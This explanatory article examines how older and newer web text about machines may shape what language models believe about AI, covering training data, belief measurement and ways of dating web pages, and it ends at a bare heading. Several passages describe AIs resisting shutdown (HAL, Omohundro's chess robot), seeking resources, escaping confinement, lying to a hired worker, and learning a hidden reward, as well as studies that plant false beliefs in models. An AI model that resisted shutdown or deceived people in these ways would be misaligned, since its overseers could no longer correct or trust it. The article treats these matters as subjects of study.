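# How the age of web text about machines shapes what language models believe about AI

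## What does it mean for a model to have beliefs about AI, and how could old text shape them?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, most of which people wrote for other people. Some of these documents describe thinking machines, such as robot novels, forum arguments about superintelligence, news stories about chatbots, and research papers. Such text, whether factual or fictional, is called AI discourse. What a chatbot says about itself, and what it does when given a task, depend in part on the AI discourse it learned from.

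Some web text about machines is old, written by people who had never seen a working language model and were guessing about the machines they described. It is unsettled how much those guesses shape what current models believe about AI. The question is also hard to state, because it requires a definition of "belief" that applies to a program.

### From web page to chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages, of which pretraining is by far the longest. The model works through a pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and predicts the next token at each position. Each error adjusts its internal numbers slightly. The result is a base model, which will continue any document but has no settled role. Midtraining follows, a short stage on selected data. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it example conversations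 and rewarding the replies they prefer.

Unlike most companies, the Allen Institute for AI discloses its training corpora. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what went into each stage of training the model of that name. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining 100 billion, and another 50 or 100 billion were used to train the model on long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of the pretraining figure.

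About three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens (76.1%) came from Common Crawl, a foundation that uses an automated crawler to copy web pages and publishes them roughly once a month. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 archives, the last from the end of 2024, which together held 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left about 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

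That procedure makes the age of training text hard to study. A crawler copies whatever is online that month, so a mailing-list post written in 1998 can sit in an archive from 2024, with a crawl date 26 years later than its writing date. When the Olmo 3 pipeline found several near-identical copies of a document, it kept the one with the latest crawl date. It also repeated pages that a quality classifier rated highly, up to seven times, and dropped the worst-rated ones. The mix of periods in a model's training data can therefore differ from the mix on the web.

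Midtraining shifts the mix again. By the paper's labels, well over half of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens are synthetic, which mostly means that other models wrote or rewrote them. All the wording in that portion is recent, even where the source material is old.

### Belief as something measurable

We can study a model's beliefs without deciding whether it has an inner life. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) defines belief functionally. On this definition, a model believes something to the extent that treating the model as a believer helps explain and predict what it does. The paper cites the philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-beliefs" for states that help explain and predict behavior in this way, whether or not they are real beliefs.

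*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether it helps to treat a model as having beliefs. The researchers gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments) and posed 16 differently worded questions or decisions about each case. They then tested whether one number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models, whose answers were too inconsistent for a single belief to summarise. None of the three domains concerned AI, so extending the result to questions about what a machine would do is an inference,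 though a fair one.

For beliefs about AI in particular, there are three things to measure.

The most direct is probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and hence to any sentence. Researchers can offer several replies to one question and see which the model favours, usually by averaging over the n tokens of the reply so that long replies suffer no penalty:

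score = (1/n) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs about the self this way, without having the model generate any text. For beliefs about AI, the same method would compare "the computer will resist being switched off" with its denial.

Another measure is how a model describes itself, either when asked what it is or in passing. For example, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts how often base models write in the first person as an AI.

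The last is conduct. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wrote 4,174 short scenarios that cast the model as an AI and offer two actions, one its developers would want and one they would not. In one scenario, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. A model's misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which it picks the unwanted action. These are multiple-choice answers, and choosing an unwanted action is very different from carrying it out.

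The measures can disagree. *Don't Ask* (2026) gathers several cases, including a finding that assistants' reports of their own personality are stable and human-like but do not match their behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test that asks a model for the probability of some hidden fact and then observes how it acts. If the action helps an observer guess the fact even after the observer has used the stated probability, the statement left out something that was guiding the action. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises a stricter standard from the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, under which belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and one verbal report cannot establish it.

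*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical version of that standard. The researchers planted false facts in a model, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents (texts that a model writes for use as training data) mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it stuck to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. Facts learned from documents often passed all three tests. Facts that the researchers only stated in the prompt influenced the model's answers, but the model abandoned them when challenged. In some cases the results were mixed. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use the law in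 physics problems, but correctly call it false when asked to find errors in a text.

So text can lead a model to believe a claim rather than just repeat it, at least when tens of thousands of documents are about that claim and it is not absurd. Claims about what AIs are like seldom seem absurd to a model, because it has little firm knowledge to test them against.

### Whose belief?

A base model can continue a 1950s robot story and a 2026 press release equally well, and the two continuations will imply different things about machines. We therefore have to specify which character is speaking when we describe what "the model" believes. Researchers use the word "persona" for any character the model can simulate, such as a historical figure, a forum troll, or the helpful assistant that users talk to.

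In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a base model to an author who must keep track of what each character wants and knows. They argue that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. One of the first things the model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, and its pre-training text already described many AIs. Marks and colleagues name HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples of bad role models among them.

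Personas also seem to be tied to historical periods. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which a model learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved more generally as if it lived in the 19th century. Marks and colleagues add that it would say the United States has 38 states, which it could not have learned from the bird names. The model had evidently learned which beliefs go together in each period, and the bird names were enough to bring out other beliefs from the 19th century.

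Post-training can also change a model's beliefs by itself. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave an 18-item survey about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored within the human range on three of the four scales. The post-trained model rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. This is only one pair of models, and none of the survey items are about AI, but the result is a reason not to attribute everything a chatbot says to its pretraining text.

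### Learning from description: the Pangolin experiment

A story about one machine can affect how another behaves through out-of-context learning, in which a model applies information from its training that appears nowhere in the prompt. Imitation doesn't fully explain the effect, because much writing about AI describes behavior without demonstrating it. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) contrasts out-of-context learning with in-context learning, where the prompt contains the information the model needs.

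Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave the standard demonstration in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots and gave each a habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its calling code, and Quokka answers everything with one fixed sentence. They trained base models on descriptions of these habits, with no examples of the habits in action. Then they prompted the models to reply as Pangolin to an English question about the weather. To succeed, the models had to apply the description of Pangolin to their own replies and answer in German.

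At first this failed. With a single description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, against 2% with no training, a gap the researchers put down to noise. When they replaced the repetitions with 300 different paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Variety did what repetition could not, and larger models did better than small ones. (That has some bearing on old text. A famous fictional computer reaches the corpus through reviews, plot summaries, jokes and arguments, which is a good deal like 300 paraphrases.)

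The results were more mixed than later retellings, which tend to say simply that the model answered in German. Under the default prompt, even with worked examples from other chatbots added to the training data, the largest GPT-3 model produced Quokka's sentence every time and scored about 70% on a chatbot that gives antonyms, but it scored zero on German. In a harder version of the test, the prompt named only the company that makes Pangolin, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents. With one particular wording, GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs in this version. These models were weak by today's standards, but Marks and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result on a newer model. After training on documents which said that it adds type hints to Python code only during evaluations, Llama Nemotron behaved that way.

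Two further experiments in the 2023 paper bear on how old and new text might interact. In one, two fictitious news sources gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots, and other training data agreed with one source more often than the other. The model learned to repeat the more reliable source, and did so 92% of the time when that source was right in three cases out of four. A model need not, then, average a 1970s account of computers with a 2025 one; it may discount whichever fits the rest of its data worse. (This was recall of descriptions only. Early attempts to get the model to act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.)

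In the other experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for writing cheerful film reviews and added an undisclosed reward, about ten times as large, for writing in German. Only models that had trained on the Pangolin documents learned to earn the larger reward, and after 500 steps they wrote in German 88% of the time. The descriptions in those documents had little visible effect by themselves, but they changed what the models learned in later training.

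This may not carry over to web text, which is about other machines rather than the model being trained. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained models on brief reactions to everyday events, all reflecting a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable. When the reactions appeared as the model's own replies, Llama 3.1 8B chose that belief 22 percentage points more often on kinds of questions that were not in the training. When the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of a person named Sam, the increase was only a little smaller, at 16.5 points. However, the researchers trained finished models, and the beliefs had nothing to do with AI.

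### Amount, content and effect

The question of whether old text shapes what models believe about AI combines three questions: how much text each period supplies, what that text says, and how strongly it affects the model. Text from before 2010 could be the source of a model's picture of machines even if the corpus contains very little of it, or could have no effect even if the corpus contains a lot.

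A bit of arithmetic keeps them apart. Suppose a model predicted its corpus perfectly. Then the probability that it continues a situation s with a behaviour b would be

P(b | s) = Σₑ wₑ(s) × Pₑ(b | s)

where e runs over the periods, wₑ(s) is the share of the text *about situation s* that comes from period e, and Pₑ(b | s) is how often that period's text follows s with b. The w terms are amounts and the P terms are content. Effect is how closely a real model follows the formula, and how much of the result survives post-training.

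A small share of the corpus can matter because the weights depend on the situation. In an example with invented numbers, old fiction is 0.1% of the whole corpus but 80% of the text about a computer that learns its operators are about to switch it off. The computer resists in 90% of those old stories and in 10% of the other text about this situation.

- Weighted by share of the whole corpus: 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10
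- Weighted by share of text on switching off a computer: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Only the second line describes what the model would predict. The millions of pages about recipes and football have no say in it.

Experiments support this, but they don't prove that old text has the same effect. When Berglund and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into their chatbot descriptions, accuracy fell only modestly, even when the web text made up 80% of the total. Tice and colleagues tested the idea that stories of misbehaving AIs make AIs misbehave. They added synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of training tokens and cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%. But they wrote thousands of these documents to match each test scenario, and few old novels match the situations a present-day assistant faces that closely.

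The argument has two weaknesses. It depends on little else covering the same situation, but people have written a great deal about switching off AIs since 2022, and every such page lowers the old stories' weight. A good predictor also uses every clue in the prompt, including clues about the date, so a conversation in a modern chat format ought to push the weight away from 1960s paperbacks and toward recent text. No published study appears to have measured these weights for text about AI, or to have varied the period of the text while holding everything else fixed.

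### The periods

Three bodies of text are worth comparing. Science fiction is the oldest and the most widely retold. Futurist and forum writing from before 2010 is far smaller, and consists of blogs, essays and mailing lists where a few people argued about machines smarter than humans, years before any existed. The third is writing since 2010, which includes news coverage, research papers, product pages and chatbot transcripts.

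The year 2010 is a convenient but somewhat arbitrary dividing line, shortly before neural networks began to make AI a regular subject of news. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 marks a sharper change. After it, large numbers of people wrote about AI systems they had used themselves, and text generated by these systems began to spread across the web. Olmo 3's crawls stop at the end of 2024, so they cover about two years of the period after ChatGPT's release.

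The categories overlap because fiction is a genre and the other two are periods. A robot novel from 2015 is both science fiction and post-2010 discourse. A 2019 fan page about HAL 9000 presents a picture of AI from 1968, but sorting by writing date alone would classify it as new.

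## What did people write about machines before 2010, and what do they write now?

Writers' tone changed as they went from guessing about thinking machines to using them. News coverage has in some ways become more alarmed, so the change was not simply from frightening stories to calm reports.

### Robots in fiction

Four types of character recur in fiction about machines. The rebel dates from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and in which artificial workers rise against their makers and spare only one man. The obedient robot comes from Isaac Asimov, whose story "Runaround" (1942) set out the Three Laws of Robotics. These require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. The machine that fears shutdown is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it and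 attacks the crew. When the survivor starts removing its memory, it tells him it is afraid. The machine that wants to be human is the hero of Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a robot that gives up its immortality so that the law will recognise it as a man.

Asimov's obedient robots are less reassuring than their reputation suggests. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. At a certain distance from the pool, its drive to obey balances its drive to survive, and it runs in circles. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls Asimov's Laws of Robotics "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

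The broadest survey of this material is by Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They went through 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity
- a life free of work, and becoming redundant
- machines that fulfil one's desires, and people who no longer need each other
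- power over others, and machines that turn against us

The rebel fits the last fear on the list, and the obedient robot fits several of the hopes. The list sorts stories by what humans want from machines, so it has no obvious place for HAL's own fear or the bicentennial man's ambition. A language model that has to play an AI also needs examples of what machines want, and fiction has plenty of them.

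*Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) describes thousands of stories and scripts that repeat the same few myths, most of them bad news, and names *Terminator*, *2001*, *Ex Machina*, *Westworld* and *The Matrix*. This is a critic's impression rather than a count of stories. Cave and Dihal's pairs suggest a more even mix of themes, but they don't show how often each one appears.

The stories reach far more people than those who read them. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI. In *Scary Robots*, British researchers asked the public about Cave and Dihal's eight hopes and fears. Most of the eight, including some of the hopes, caused more concern than excitement.

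### From electronic brains to the singularity

By the 1940s, journalists were speculating about real computers, then commonly called "electronic brains". Oxford University Press (2018) collects some of the coverage on its blog. Newspapers warned that thinking machines would make workers redundant and that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". They found a pilot version of Alan Turing's ACE computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The press came closer in November 1946, when it reported that Turing had predicted that asking a machine a question would be as easy as asking a man.

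The futurist writing of the 1990s took extinction more seriously and tried to argue that it could happen. Its founding text is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He started from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reasoned that once a machine was more intelligent than its designers, it could design a better one, which could do the same, and people would lose control of the progress. He took this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell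 them how to control it.

Vinge doubted that such a machine would be docile. He wrote that it would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confinement would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. Building in rules like Asimov's would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would therefore favour the dangerous version.

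Members of the Extropians mailing list, who hoped that technology would free humans from ageing and other biological limits, took up these ideas. *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Burkhead, 1999) contains a typical exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, gave 2020 as his most realistic date for the "transcendence" of a seed AI, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Another member concluded that they needed a spaceship, and perhaps a colony on Mars. Lyle Burkhead told them they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists.

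Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code. In *Re: Singularity?* (1999), he imagined one loose on the internet with access to a nanotechnology lab, and expected everything to be over "before anyone has time to panic".

SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list dedicated to the discussion, began in February 2000. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, it covered transhumanism, superintelligent AI and risks to human existence. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, one member recalled in 2004 having once believed that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

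The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached far more readers with a more optimistic version. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that people would merge with machines rather than compete with them.

### Friendly AI, paperclips and a chess robot

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to turn the worry about harmful AI into a design problem. He defined "Friendly AI" as AI that can make and pursue real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans without harming them. The book-length document distinguishes supergoals, which a mind wants for their own sake, from subgoals, which it wants only as steps toward something else. New facts can change the subgoals without changing the supergoals, so designers need to get the supergoals right.

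Yudkowsky was dismissive of films about AI. He called political rebellion by AIs an absurdity in one chapter title, because he thought resentment was a product of human evolution that a designed mind would have no reason to share. But he also discussed a sceptic's scenario in which an AI, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), converts the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity, without malice, because people are in the way of its goal.

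The paperclip maximiser, the best-known thought experiment of the period, is the same scenario with paperclips in place of mathematics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first uses it to show that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence's only goal might be to serve humanity, with no urge to revolt, or it might be to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. He later uses it to warn that a well-meaning team of programmers could get the goal system wrong, leading the machine to turn first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

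Yudkowsky probably mentioned paperclips in public before Bostrom did. On March 11, 2003, he referred in passing on the Extropians list to an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of them, and nobody seems to have found an earlier example. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that opened on July 28 of that year. Since academics usually submit such papers months in advance, the dates don't show who thought of the example first. By February 2004, Yudkowsky could mention "making lots of paperclips" on SL4 as one thing an AI might do, without needing to explain it, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*.

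The two men also drew different lessons from the story. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, many readers take it to be about people who give an AI the wrong goal, which is Bostrom's second use. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case where people give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on an aim that looks arbitrary to us.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, supplied the general argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present in an advanced AI unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In a talk on the paper, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, later put online, he used a robot that only wants to play chess. His argument goes roughly like this:

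1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and never be better off. A system that can modify itself will remove such flaws and end up maximising one consistent measure of value, its utility function.
3. It will protect that function, because a future self with different goals would do less for the present ones.
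4. A robot that has been switched off plays no more chess, so it will try to prevent that.
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, energy and matter, so it will try to acquire them, whoever gets hurt.

Omohundro allowed for a few odd exceptions to the third step, but said the argument held for any architecture, including neural networks. The argument applies only to systems that understand the world beyond their immediate task. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had no knowledge of anything beyond chess, so it did not try to stop anyone from unplugging it.

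HAL and the chess robot both resist being switched off, HAL because it is afraid and the robot because it has worked out that it could not play chess if it were off. A reader can tell these motives apart, but if a model has learned only that machines resist, nobody could tell from its behaviour alone which kind of text it learned this from.

### What the early forums had in common

In the last years before 2010, this discussion took place on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias from November 2006. In February 2009, Yudkowsky's posts were used to start LessWrong, which recruited some of its users from SL4. In late 2008 the two men debated on Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could,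 while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many competing systems.

Most of this writing describes the same kind of machine, a single agent with one fixed goal that programmers wrote into it. Bostrom recommended this design because he thought a clearly identified top goal would be stable, so a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly. Almost nobody imagined a program that learns to predict billions of documents, can play any character in them, and has no goal that anyone wrote down.

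Not everyone imagined AI as a lone agent. Vinge thought that large computer networks might "wake up", and Kurzweil wrote about humans merging with machines. Nor did everyone assume that programmers would write an AI's goals by hand. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, argued with Yudkowsky on SL4 about AIs that learn from examples and rewards. *Creating Friendly AI* describes an AI that asks its programmers about hypothetical cases and generalises from their answers, which is close to modern post-training, though Yudkowsky added that no competent programmer would rely on this without strong ideas about the design. The idea that an AI might learn what to be from reading discussions like these is missing.

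### Thirty years of the New York Times

Newspaper coverage over the same decades was different. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied more than 3 million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all, and paid three people to rate how relevant each one was to AI and how optimistic it was, and to mark which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

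Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when enthusiasm and funding collapsed, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the thirty years studied, but some worries grew. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study, and the share that expressed concern about jobs increased sharply toward the end. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined.

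The rise in fear of losing control rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if a single reader marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. But they found the same rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, using a classifier trained on the newspaper paragraphs, so it is unlikely to be specific to one newspaper.

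Articles linked AI to space weapons and speech in the late 1980s, to chess in the late 1990s, and to driverless vehicles, start-ups and "doomsday" after 2010. Only short abstracts were available for 1956 to 1986. Of these, 40 mention AI, the earliest from 1977, and 247 mention robots. In the 1950s, "robot" often meant a guided missile.

So the old text about machines is a mix of hope and fear. A reader of the Times in 1990 would have found more hope than fear, a few years before Vinge predicted the end of the human era.

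### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, took up the story where it matters most for current models. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. (The abstract speaks of a tenfold increase, but these figures give a little over six.)

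The researchers then used software to label the situation that each sentence describes and the part that AI plays in it. The word "warning", for instance, implies someone who warns and something they warn about. The share of articles with at least one situation involving danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of warnings tripled. Two people read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it.

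Much of the new danger was mundane, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of danger sentences about vague threats from AI in general also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. So some of the newer text adds to the older fears instead of diluting them.

These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Fast and Horvitz measured optimism in a single prestigious newspaper, while Ryazanov and colleagues measured danger on popular websites. Ryazanov and colleagues also searched those sites through Google, which may favour recent pages. An article can also be hopeful and mention a risk. Ryazanov and colleagues note in their review that most studies from before ChatGPT found coverage was positive overall, though a few saw it turning slightly more negative.

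ChatGPT also appeared in the news in a new role, often as a party to a conversation that receives requests and gives answers, while AI in general appeared mostly as a technology or a tool that people use. Yet the share of sentences that describe "AI" itself as thinking or speaking fell slightly, from 3.2% to 2.3%, perhaps because people had begun to use the word in so many other contexts.

News is only part of the writing since 2010. Product pages advertise assistants that will save the reader time. Business and policy writing covers executives, markets and laws, often with little about what the machines are like. Machine-learning papers treat a model as an object to train and score, as in the experiment that taught GPT-3 about an invented chatbot named Pangolin. Users write complaints, including about laziness, which novelists and futurists don't seem to have warned of. In December 2023,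 so many users said GPT-4 had become lazy that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the complaints.

Safety reports describe what real models did in tests, but their findings change as people retell them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4 hired a person through the website Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle and lied about being a robot. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), calls his account "wildly misleading" and compares it with the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. Training data drawn from the web probably contains the anecdote more often than the transcripts.

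Chatbot transcripts are a strange addition because machines wrote part of what they say about AI. Many contain some form of the phrase "as an AI language model", followed by a list of things the chatbot cannot do. Others are recent but read like older science fiction. In February 2023 the New York Times published a long conversation in which the reporter Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about its hidden "shadow self", and it replied that it wanted to be alive.

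### Old ideas on new pages

Writers also keep retelling and reprinting the old material. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* explained Bostrom's 2003 paper to people who had become addicted to a browser game about making paperclips. In a blog post, the computer scientist Venkat Arun questions whether a world of paperclip makers would really be so barren, and suggests that it might evolve something like culture. Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026) argues that science fiction had today's debates about machine consciousness and runaway machines long ago. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted their 2008 blog posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

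The table compares how each body of text treats five common framings. It is based on an interpretation of the works described above and does not measure how often each framing appears in a training corpus.

| Framing | Fiction | Futurist and forum writing before 2010 | Other writing since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Usually in the background, since a tool makes a dull character | Rejected for superintelligence by Vinge and Bostrom | The usual role of AI in the news that Ryazanov and colleagues studied |
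| Servant | Asimov's robots under the Three Laws (1942) | A superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity | The helpful assistant of product pages |
| Rebel | *R.U.R.* (1920) | Dismissed by Yudkowsky as a projection of human instincts | Worries about losing control; references to *Terminator* |
| Optimiser | Uncommon | The paperclip maker (2003) and the chess robot (2008) | Retellings of both; research on models that pursue the wrong goal |
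| Person | HAL (1968); "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) | Treated as a mistake, because artificial minds may be nothing like ours | The chatbot as a partner in conversation; the Bing transcript |

Vocabulary is often a better clue to period than framing:

- **1940s to 1960s:** "electronic brain", "thinking machine", "ultraintelligent machine"
- **1980s:** "expert system", a program that applies rules collected from human specialists
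- **1990s and 2000s:** "the Singularity", "seed AI", "Friendly AI", "supergoal", "transhuman"
- **2010s:** "deep learning", the training of neural networks with many layers
- **Since about 2020:** "large language model", "prompt", "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a chatbot to break its rules), "hallucination" (a confident falsehood from a model)

Even these words can mislead about a text's age. Old terms persist in recent writing. LessWrong still has an entry for "seed AI", and anyone writing a history of the subject will use "electronic brain". Terms that sound recent also appear in older texts. "Large Language Models in Machine Translation", a 2007 paper from Google, is about large tables of word sequences and how often each one occurs, which could not hold a conversation.

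## How can anyone tell when a web page was written?

To measure how much of a training corpus is old, researchers need a date for each document, but web pages seldom carry a reliable one. Most of the convenient ways to estimate the date make old text look recent.

Some clues set limits on when a page was written. If an archive copied a page in 2006, the text in that copy was written by then. A sentence that mentions ChatGPT was written in November 2022 or later. Only a date added by the author or the publishing software is meant to give the writing date itself, and it can be too early or too late.

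### The crawl date

Common Crawl's index gives the time the crawler copied each page, to the second, but the page may have been written years earlier. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) uses the official specification of XML, a format for structured documents, as an example. The specification dates from 2008, but the crawler fetched it on June 13, 2021, at 17:36:57.

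A page's crawl date can be later than the date it was written, but never earlier, because a crawler cannot copy a page before it exists. Common Crawl has nothing from before 2008, so dating by crawl would place Vinge's 1993 talk and all of the 1990s Extropians list in 2008 or later, and probably much later.

### Dates from the server and the page

Web servers can send a header called Last-Modified along with a page, which should give the time of its last change. Thompson found it on about 17% of the responses in a 2019 archive, some 600 million in all, with credible dates going back to the late 20th century. The header could therefore date some pages to before the 2008 floor, but many servers build a page when someone requests it and report that time as the last change. Among 7.4 million pages with the header that Common Crawl copied on two days in September 2023, 53% gave exactly the time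 of the crawl and 70% came within three seconds of it. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) reports that many servers deliberately return recent dates to persuade search engines to keep visiting.

*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) explains how to spot the worst errors in the dates that servers give for a page's last change. A server that works properly gives a date before the archive copied the page, while one that reports the current time gives a date within a second or two of the copy. Researchers can easily find and discard the second kind. The remaining dates still tend to be too late for old text, since fixing a typo or moving a file to a new server can change the date.

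Publishing software often writes a date into the page's code, either in ordinary HTML tags or in JSON-LD, a block of structured data meant for search engines. It may also put the date in the page's address or print it above the text. Klimin (2026) used such clues in *ReGKG-2025* to rebuild 281,620 records for a news database that had lost about two and a half weeks of articles in 2025. JSON-LD supplied 62% of the dates and HTML metadata another 20%. About 14% came from a fallback in the extraction software, which found the day but not the time.

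In 2.9% of these records, the archive had copied the article before its supposed publication, so either the date was wrong or the page had changed since. This check needs no outside information, but it catches only dates that are too late. It works best when archives copy pages soon after publication, and they copied most of Klimin's articles within hours. If an archive first copied a 1999 essay in 2003, the date in the metadata could be four years late and still pass.

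Metadata can also make a text look too old. *BioStudyBench* (2026) notes that a record with no month or day can be dated January 1, which makes a December text look eleven months older than it is. This error matters little here unless the text was written near the boundary between two periods.

A bigger problem is that old pages often have no metadata. *Twenty-Five Shades of Greycite* (2013) found none on a significant number of websites, including most of the web's own standards documents. *It's All About The Cards* (2021) argues that sharing on social media probably encouraged sites to add it. If so, metadata is least likely on pages from before social media, which are the pages that matter here.

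For forum and mailing-list posts, the date in the visible text is usually the best evidence, provided that the software picks the right one. A thread can contain dozens of posts from different years, so a single date for the whole page will be wrong for most of them. *Harvest* (2021), a toolkit for extracting forum posts, looks for dates near the posts, rejects a set of dates if their number does not match the number of posts, and prefers dates that run in order. It also discards dates before April 30, 1993, which is sensible for web forums but would exclude older newsgroup and mailing-list messages that someone later put on the web. Date formats can also be ambiguous, since 03/04/2004 means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in Britain.

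### Pages that change after their date

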